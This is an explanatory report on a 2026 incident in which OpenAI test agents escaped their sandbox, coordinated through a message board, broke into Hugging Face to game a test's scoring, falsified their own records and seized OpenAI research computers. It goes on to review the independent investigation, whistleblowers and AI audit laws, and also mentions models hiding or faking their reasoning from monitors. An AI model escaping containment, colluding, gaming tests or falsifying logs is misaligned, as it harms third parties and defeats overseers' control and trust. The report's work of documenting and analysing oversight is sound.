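In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Agents running on those models left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the incident within days, so the public learned of it without waiting for a state summary. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, on terms that gave OpenAI a good deal of control.

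### Missed signs inside OpenAI

Agents had been misusing OpenAI's internal software for two months before the attack. According to the company's technical report, one agent left the first note for the others on 12 May. Late that month an internal team noticed activity on the message board and saw that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and found that agents were exchanging messages, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

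The software failed on 4 July, and the next day responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the failure did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Different employees had each seen part of the problem. Each of these earlier events was a near miss, and the public heard about none of them until after the attack.

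### Who revealed what

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It suspected an AI agent but did not say whose. According to KQED, the company said the industry had been forecasting this kind of threat. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face then told them it had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own inquiry.

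OpenAI published a notice on 21 July, only one day after making the connection. It had little chance of keeping the matter quiet, because Hugging Face had the server address and, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, had already contacted the FBI. In the earlier calculation about when disclosure is in a company's interest, the chance of exposure was close to 1. The notice is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do after an incident that no outsider had noticed, and OpenAI had not announced the near misses in May and June.

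In the notice, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had been trying to obtain the answers to a test. It did not mention the message board or the earlier alerts, and it encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called the notice "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July, saying that the company was still investigating. Two days later Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release the details so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. On 28 July OpenAI said that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. The next day Hugging Face published a detailed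 post-mortem, and OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood would examine the models' behaviour.

OpenAI first described the message board on 5 August, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The speakers also said the agents' activity went back to May. On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page technical report, which covered the missed signs and the company's response but omitted the exact prompt it had given the agents. METR and Redwood published their 91-page report the same day. It gave the first count of the agents involved and described attempts by agents to falsify records of their own actions.

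The outside report also changed the accepted explanation of the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the test's answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. In *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, Platformer corrected its earlier coverage on this point. OpenAI's technical report still said that the models had tried to steal solutions from Hugging Face, but the accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), acknowledged that most of the agents already had the right answer.

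### What the investigators agreed to

Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits.

OpenAI chose the period the outside investigators could study, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records they saw dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI said it chose the end date because the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place then. The investigation therefore left out a later episode, between 13 and 19 July, in which the agents gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. This episode was arguably more dangerous, because a company that loses control of its research computers may also lose the means of stopping its models.

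The agreement listed seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. METR had already proposed questions much like these six. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. The investigators found that the test had contributed, partly because an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs could not be broken into in the intended way.

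None of the seven questions concerned OpenAI's managers or staff. The investigators could not examine the 27 June decision to let the test continue, although it fell within the agreed dates, because the terms excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The terms also excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

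OpenAI paid no fee, but it gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. It could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the scope and terms. It removed some technical details as trade secrets and allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each cut. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

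Readers need that statement to tell whether something missing from the report was cut, but they still have to take the investigators' word for what was important. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

These terms were better than some METR had accepted before. In *gpt-oss methodology review*, METR (2025) assessed OpenAI's safety tests for another model under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post for the company's approval. A company has less control over a report if it can only cut confidential facts than if it can withhold approval of the whole text.

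### How the access widened

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, the full set of 1.2 million entries. In their draft of 1 August, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was.

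OpenAI invited the outside investigators back. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a list of the data they would need to be sure of seeing everything relevant, but offered to continue without the full data if they could describe the gap in their report. OpenAI chose that option, saying that the full data would take much longer to assemble.

During their second visit, the investigators measured the gap in their transcripts by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. In their next draft, on 7 August, they warned that they might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity, and collected a larger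 set of transcripts.

The third visit, on 15 and 16 August, brought the investigators' total to about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had selected the new ones with a simple text search that the investigators could check. When they repeated their test, they traced 99 of 100 messages to agents in the set. They learned only then that some agents had succeeded in falsifying records, and they found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, they would probably have published without this finding.

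OpenAI deserves some credit for checking the investigators' criticism, confirming it and acting on it within days. But the investigators could not demand anything. The strongest pressure they could apply was to say publicly that their evidence was incomplete, which would also have made the report less useful to OpenAI. That worked for the transcripts but did not change the dates or the questions.

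### Analysis by one of the models involved

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so three people could not read them all. The investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model.

The AI assistants wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. When an agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code in harmless-sounding terms, the assistant reporting on it did not make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that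 the model had lied to them, but said they could not rule it out.

Some findings depend on this analysis more than others. The figure of about 1,200 agents closely matches the number of transcripts the text search found. The figure of 700 attackers and many of the conclusions about motive come from GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of the transcripts, although the investigators read selected passages themselves. A model from another developer would have had less in common with the agents under investigation, but using one might have meant giving OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor.

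OpenAI also controlled how fast the investigators could work, because it set the limit on their use of the model. At their request, it raised that limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. A less helpful company could have refused and still said that it had provided every record.

### The next invitation

In a footnote, the investigators disclosed a non-financial conflict of interest, because METR relies on good relations with AI companies. The investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and wrote that this had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They said they stood by their substantive claims.

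Few investigators admit this kind of thing, and the admission makes the rest of the report easier to trust, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher. According to its website, METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers, though it uses many free tokens. These protections do not help here because METR still needs those companies to let it in. US air crash investigators can risk offending an airline because it cannot refuse them access next time.

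### What METR had asked for

On 28 July, the day before it accepted OpenAI's terms, METR set out what a full investigation would need. Two months earlier, its *Frontier Risk Report* had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some had escaped from test environments, faked results or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR non-public information for that report. The Decoder reported that METR now wanted companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the root causes of the worst ones. METR wanted independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them in depth.

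| What METR proposed | What it got from OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | Transcripts covering slightly more than 90 per cent of message board activity from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
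| Experiments that remove parts of the training data, for the most thorough investigations | Outside the agreed scope |
| A judgement on whether the planned repairs would work | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI had a reasonable safety argument for withholding the main model. It had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. But without the model, the investigators could not test whether its agents would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances, which was one of METR's original questions.

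The largest gap is that the public has an independent account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of why they did it and whether it could happen again. OpenAI studied the training and found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. It also said that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both claims are plausible, and OpenAI published charts of the training trends, but METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their terms did not include checking it.

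METR acknowledged in its proposal that a full investigation might take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The August report established those basic facts, and OpenAI can decide whether anyone carries out the full investigation.

### The five questions

The investigation was a single project, so it could not last the way a review body can. The answers to the five questions still show how independent it was.

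OpenAI created the outside investigation by agreement and chose which organisations to invite. The investigation ended when the report appeared. METR is a standing organisation, but it has no legal mandate to investigate the next incident. It did not charge for its work, though the analysis depended on free credits from OpenAI. The investigators could request evidence but not compel it, and they had no direct access to the company's systems. They could publish their conclusions, but OpenAI could make cuts.

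The outside investigation was formally weaker than the Cyber Safety Review Board, which answered to the government rather than the company under review. METR and Redwood still saw a great deal, including over a thousand transcripts that OpenAI said were unredacted. They got the transcripts because OpenAI cooperated, as Microsoft did with the board in 2024.

### Was it a good precedent?

METR and Redwood had reason to write that the exercise set "an excellent precedent". OpenAI admitted outsiders while its own inquiry was still going on, and Platformer points out that it was not obliged to make so much public. The investigators corrected an important fact and published their terms, so readers can judge the limits of the investigation. If other developers did the same after their own incidents, the public would know far more than it can learn from company press releases.

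Critics can object that the company under investigation chose both the investigators and the evidence. This criticism became much weaker for the transcripts by the third visit, when the investigators could measure how much they had. It remains strong for the dates and the questions, which kept the investigators away from the takeover of OpenAI's own computers and from the staff who had let the tests continue.

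A voluntary precedent also has a selection problem. OpenAI could present this incident as the work of an unreleased model in an unusual test, with no harm to its customers. A developer whose managers had ignored repeated warnings about a product on sale would have much more to lose from an investigation, and could choose not to invite one.

In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of the House of Representatives soon complained that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs. Common Dreams reported that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI used METR's findings to argue for a federal agency that would investigate AI companies.

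In September Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened his own investigation. He accused OpenAI of leaving important details out of its August report, according to CyberScoop. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reported that he gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records of how it had handled rogue AI activity. Hawley also called it reckless to keep testing after the first signs of trouble, a decision that METR and Redwood had not been free to examine.

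## AI company insiders and the journalists who report on them, 2024 to 2026

METR and Redwood could study OpenAI's agents but not its managers' decisions. Outsiders learn about such decisions mostly from current and former employees, often through a reporter. Some of these employees have lost their jobs, and American law gives employees little protection if they talk to the press.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

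*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) identified who revealed each reported fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 19 per cent, industry regulators 16 per cent, the media 14 per cent, auditors 14 per cent and the SEC only 6 per cent. The final version, published in 2010, covers 216 cases and lowers the employees' share to 17 per cent.

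People with an explicit duty to look for fraud found 35 per cent of cases before the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 and slightly more than half afterwards. The law seems to have made them more effective, but people without that duty still found nearly half the cases.

Of the employees publicly named as having exposed fraud, 82 per cent said that their company had dismissed them, pushed them out or changed their duties. Financial rewards encouraged employees to come forward. Under US law, people who expose fraud against the government can keep part of the money it recovers. Employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the rewards had led to more frivolous lawsuits.

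Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) write that the hope of a better reputation generally gives people little reason to expose fraud, except for journalists working on large cases. A reporter can become famous by exposing Enron but gains little from exposing a little-known company. If the same is true of AI, reporters will watch OpenAI and Anthropic closely and largely ignore smaller developers.

The study could include only detected frauds, a problem Dyck, Morse and Zingales returned to in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023). When Arthur Andersen collapsed, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to check the books carefully. By comparing these companies with others, the three economists estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light.

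Fraud is also easier to recognise than a dangerous AI project. It is illegal by definition, and an outsider can compare a company's accounts with its bank records. An AI researcher may want to report a risk that is legal and that equally qualified colleagues consider acceptable.

### What insiders and reporters contribute

An insider has documents and knows what they mean. The doctors who exposed Paolo Macchiarini, for example, could compare his published papers with his patients' records because they worked at the hospital. At an AI company, an engineer might know which alert staff ignored and which log would prove it. But most insiders see only part of a company, and some have a grudge or a financial interest.

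A reporter can check one employee's story against documents and other people's accounts, ask the company for its side, and leave out details that would help an attacker. Reporters also reach people who can act. Peter Buxtun complained about the Tuskegee study for years without result, but Jean Heller's story led to its end within months. Reporters can also protect a source's identity. California's constitution shields them from contempt charges for refusing to name a source, although Congress has passed no similar law for federal courts.

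Technical claims are harder to check. A reporter cannot run an unreleased model to see whether it hides its reasoning, and ten employees who agree may all have heard the same rumour. Documents are therefore especially valuable, as they were in reporting on OpenAI in 2024.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, left the company. Leike complained publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", but most people who left OpenAI said very little. On 17 May Kelsey Piper of *Vox* reported one possible reason. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

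Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, said the equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Four days later Piper published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from the ban on criticism unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

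The dispute lasted about a week. The documents left little to argue about, and OpenAI could drop the terms without delaying a product. It also needed to keep hiring researchers, who would have disliked such a contract. The reversal did not create any outside oversight, and former employees had already kept quiet for years. In July, *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements also discouraged staff from talking to regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to do so.

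### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, earlier that year. Transformer reported his account in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI was badly unprepared to stop foreign spies from stealing its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or research secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members. He said that managers were angry and gave him an official warning.

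Some months later, Aschenbrenner shared another document, on safety planning, with outside researchers. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing such drafts was normal at OpenAI. The company objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, which he said resembled its own public statements. He also said OpenAI told him it would only have warned him if he had not written the earlier memo. OpenAI told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that his security concerns had not led to his departure, and disputed his description of its security. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the company's records.

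Aschenbrenner's memo also helps explain why leaks from AI companies can be dangerous. An employee who reveals that a company guards its models badly may show thieves where to look. A leaked training method can help a less careful competitor build a more powerful model. Frequent leaks can also make managers share information with fewer employees, leaving fewer people to notice problems.

In 2026, three safety researchers said that a leak reported in *The Information* had undermined their own work. The article was about new AI designs that would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and the researchers had been trying to persuade several companies to limit such designs.

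These dangers are a good reason not to publish technical details, but not a reason to hide OpenAI's exit terms, which contained no technical secrets. An employee could also report a security weakness safely if there were a trustworthy official to receive it.

### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. The signatories pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, but many of the risks they worried about were still unregulated.

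The signatories asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to let staff discuss these risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets. They also wanted an anonymous way to report concerns to a company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with the right expertise. They asked companies not to punish employees who made confidential information about risks public after that process failed. The signatories thought employees should be free to take their concerns to the public until such a process existed.

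Companies had reason to dislike that last request, since an employee who considered the process a failure could then publish secrets. The signatories tried to limit this risk by asking employees not to release confidential information unnecessarily. OpenAI said it agreed that debate was important and pointed to its anonymous staff hotline, and it later published its policy on raising concerns. However, a company-run hotline does not give employees an independent organisation to turn to.

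### The resignations of Coxon and Robinson

Two years later, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic attracted far more attention than the letter had. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. He left in September 2026 over concerns about irresponsible AI development, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He warned that the companies' race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that his resignation drew more than 100 million views within days.

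Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Senior employees rarely support a departing critic so openly, and Hubinger's support made it difficult to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled outsider.

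The news coverage was more about Coxon's opinion of the risks than about any hidden event. His experience makes that opinion worth hearing, but investigators cannot check a prediction of extinction the way reporters could check a contract shown to them by OpenAI's former staff. Heller's story, by contrast, had identified a specific study that officials could stop.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. The public relies on those reports, and Robinson, as the person responsible for them, would have known what the company left out.

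### Axios and the tens of thousands of incidents

By then, OpenAI had begun to disclose more on its own. On 16 September it announced six more incidents and a new process for staff to report safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Ten days later, the news site Axios reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider a problem. These included models escaping from test environments, trying to avoid monitoring and taking over websites.

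Axios's figure came from unnamed sources. It includes failed attempts and tests in which researchers deliberately tried to make a model misbehave, and most of the cases are not known to have caused harm. Companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests. If a developer ran 500,000 and found a problem in 2 per cent, it would have 10,000 cases to examine. Many of these would be neither accidents nor near misses, so the figure is not comparable with the totals in the public incident databases.

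A total count of escape attempts can mislead if it leaves out the test conditions. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from a test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs in one experiment, but the task was impossible to complete without escaping.

Other parts of the story are easier to confirm. OpenAI told Axios on the record that it had paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. In the days before, the public had learned that OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and broken into an Australian government website. Going by Axios's figure, cases like these were a small part of what the companies were investigating.

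In November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources said many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could ever be safe to release. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted to stop training new models. Sources also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

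An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe", and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither reply contradicts the employees. But the story does not establish how many people at each company share their view, and readers cannot test what the sources said about the models.

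### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own inquiry. The company said all three had mishandled sensitive information. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of violations but did not give details or connect the dismissals to METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

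Korbak said a manager told him privately that OpenAI was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting the reason in writing. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing company secrets.

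Wang's case was different. She had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, but OpenAI said she had accessed it improperly. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Wang had asked the IT department to remove her access, but that it failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

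Korbak and colleagues also denied leaking to *The Information*. They said Korbak had followed the company's policies at the time, when OpenAI was still writing rules for an unprecedented investigation. They also said Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing documents and had kept his managers informed. They feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or give outside investigators less access.

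OpenAI rejected this account. It said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an internal memo said that OpenAI strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

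A company is entitled to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and privacy or legal advice may prevent it from explaining why. But OpenAI's silence leaves its remaining staff unable to tell which conversations are safe. Aschenbrenner described a similar problem in 2024, saying he had thought it was normal practice to share a document with outside researchers. In their letter, the three researchers asked for clear written rules, which would protect both a company's secrets and its employees.

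The dispute also shows a weakness in voluntary investigations. METR could publish the terms of its access and report what OpenAI withheld, but it could not protect the employees who helped it. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for dismissing Korbak, the next person in his position may answer only the exact questions investigators ask. An investigator with legal powers could question employees under rules that protected them.

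### What the disclosures changed

Coxon drew public attention almost at once, but the companies were already under pressure. After the Hugging Face attack in July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development. OpenAI's announcements in September came after all of this, and no one can separate Coxon's influence from the effect of the attack.

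Altman made the most relevant promise on 12 September, when he said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Korbak and colleagues describe this as continuing access like an employee's, which would be much better than the few days at a time METR had in August. OpenAI repeated the promise after the dismissals, but a company can narrow or withdraw its own promise.

Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse repeated a report by the news site Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. The News International went further and credited his letter with bringing the three senators together.

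Coxon's part in the talks is less clear. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, a summary of reporting by Punchbowl News, the senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic wanted developers to disclose risks publicly, and opposed giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to stop activities through injunctions. Semafor's original story, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* by Gold (2026), described the bill as already in progress. Coxon's resignation may have made the talks more urgent, but these reports do not establish that it started them.

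The renewed attention did not settle the arguments either. A day after reporting the momentum, Gold described concerns raised by Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By 16 September there was little chance of action before the November elections, according to Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). At the end of the month, nineteen days after Gold's first story, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The senators had not yet agreed on their main provisions, whereas Congress had a nearly finished drug bill when the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths alarmed the public in 1937.

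### What whistleblower laws cover

California's SB 53, which requires developers to report incidents, also gives some of their employees whistleblower protections. The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress in May 2025.

| | California: SB 53 | European Union | Grassley's bill |
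|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | People who learn of a breach through work, including contractors and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or failure to respond to a serious public danger |
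| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers or internal investigators | The company or a public authority | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers |
| Does it protect disclosure to the press? | No | Sometimes, such as when authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent | No |

SB 53 prevents developers from enforcing contracts that stop employees from making protected reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

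SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out most of a company's engineers. Coxon worked on pre-training, so he might not have counted as a protected employee. An older California law would protect any employee who told the government about a suspected legal violation, but much of what worries AI researchers is lawful. SB 53 protects reports about some lawful conduct, but only if the danger meets its high threshold for catastrophic risk. An employee who reports something less serious may find out in court that SB 53 does not apply.

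Grassley's bill would cover more of these cases. Aschenbrenner's warning about theft, for example, closely fits its definition of a security weakness. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes another federal draft from June 2026 that would protect AI whistleblowers and require large developers to report serious safety incidents to the government. Supporters of such bills still have to decide how much danger justifies revealing a secret, because a low threshold would protect some employees who were mistaken.

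Equity can keep people quiet even when a contract does not. Employees who lose their jobs usually lose their unvested shares too, and suing to recover them may take years. Staff at a private company can generally sell their shares only when the company arranges or permits it, so even former employees may want to stay on good terms with it. Anthropic's stock market listing in autumn 2026 makes its shares easier to sell and brings its staff under federal laws that protect people who report fraud against shareholders. The SEC can also pay rewards for such reports. But employees who own shares have a reason to avoid news that would lower the price, and neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers a reward to offset this.

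The law often does not protect employees who take a technical warning to the people best able to judge it. California's attorney general can enforce the law but does not specialise in how AI agents behave. METR does specialise in this, but SB 53 does not protect an employee who takes evidence there. The 2024 letter had asked for a recipient that was both independent and expert. The closest existing example is the EU's AI Office, which employs technical staff and opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. It can investigate general-purpose models, but European protection may not help an employee in San Francisco with an American employer and contract.

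## Review bodies created and proposed around the July 2026 incident

Employees of American AI companies still have no independent, expert body where they can safely report dangers. But in the summer of 2026, California and Illinois passed laws on outside auditors for AI, and members of Congress proposed several more. OpenAI gave more outsiders access, and the European Commission began questioning AI companies. Lawmakers had drafted many of these measures before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the dates matter in judging what the publicity achieved.

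### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies the state recognises as competent to assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Newsom said concerns raised by "recent incidents" had confirmed the need for safeguards, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

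The first law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for IVOs. The agency must decide what applicants have to submit, how to judge them, and when to suspend or remove IVOs. It has to consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and is free from the control of the companies it would assess. An IVO may charge those companies a market rate but can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The 2028 deadline applies only to the rules, so the first IVO could come later, though Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, describes it as the deadline for certifying IVOs.

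Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. It can black out trade secrets if it describes what kind of information it removed and keeps the original for five years. The law does not require it to publish its findings on any particular company.

The second law covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), only registered auditors may carry out these audits from 1 January 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that auditors will pay a yearly fee and that anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency. The agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An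 earlier version also barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that rule and delayed the register by two years.

Neither law requires anyone to hire an auditor. SB 813 states this explicitly, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. A court can consider an audit when someone sues a developer over harm, but the audit does not decide the case, so a developer risks little by ignoring the IVOs.

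The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists earlier attempts to make audits compulsory, including an early version of SB 53, the 2025 law that requires developers to report serious incidents. None of these audit requirements had become law by July 2026. Trade associations had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no agreed procedures and no professional rules for auditors, and the committee concluded that this was the main obstacle. The problem is circular, because few organisations will train auditors before there are clients, and legislators hesitate to require audits before there are qualified auditors.

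The two laws are meant to break that circle by building up the profession first. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that they were a first step towards a system with more "required or expected audits". She may be right, but the history of ethics committees is a reason for caution, because few medical departments had written procedures for reviewing research until the Public Health Service made review a condition of its grants.

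### How SB 813 lost its commission

By spring 2025 McNerney had replaced the text of SB 813, originally a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records, with a plan for the attorney general to recognise private bodies that would certify AI models. In the first version of the plan, a developer sued over harm caused by a certified model could have used the certificate as a defence. A later version reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. Either rule would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but would also have made it harder for people with genuine claims to win.

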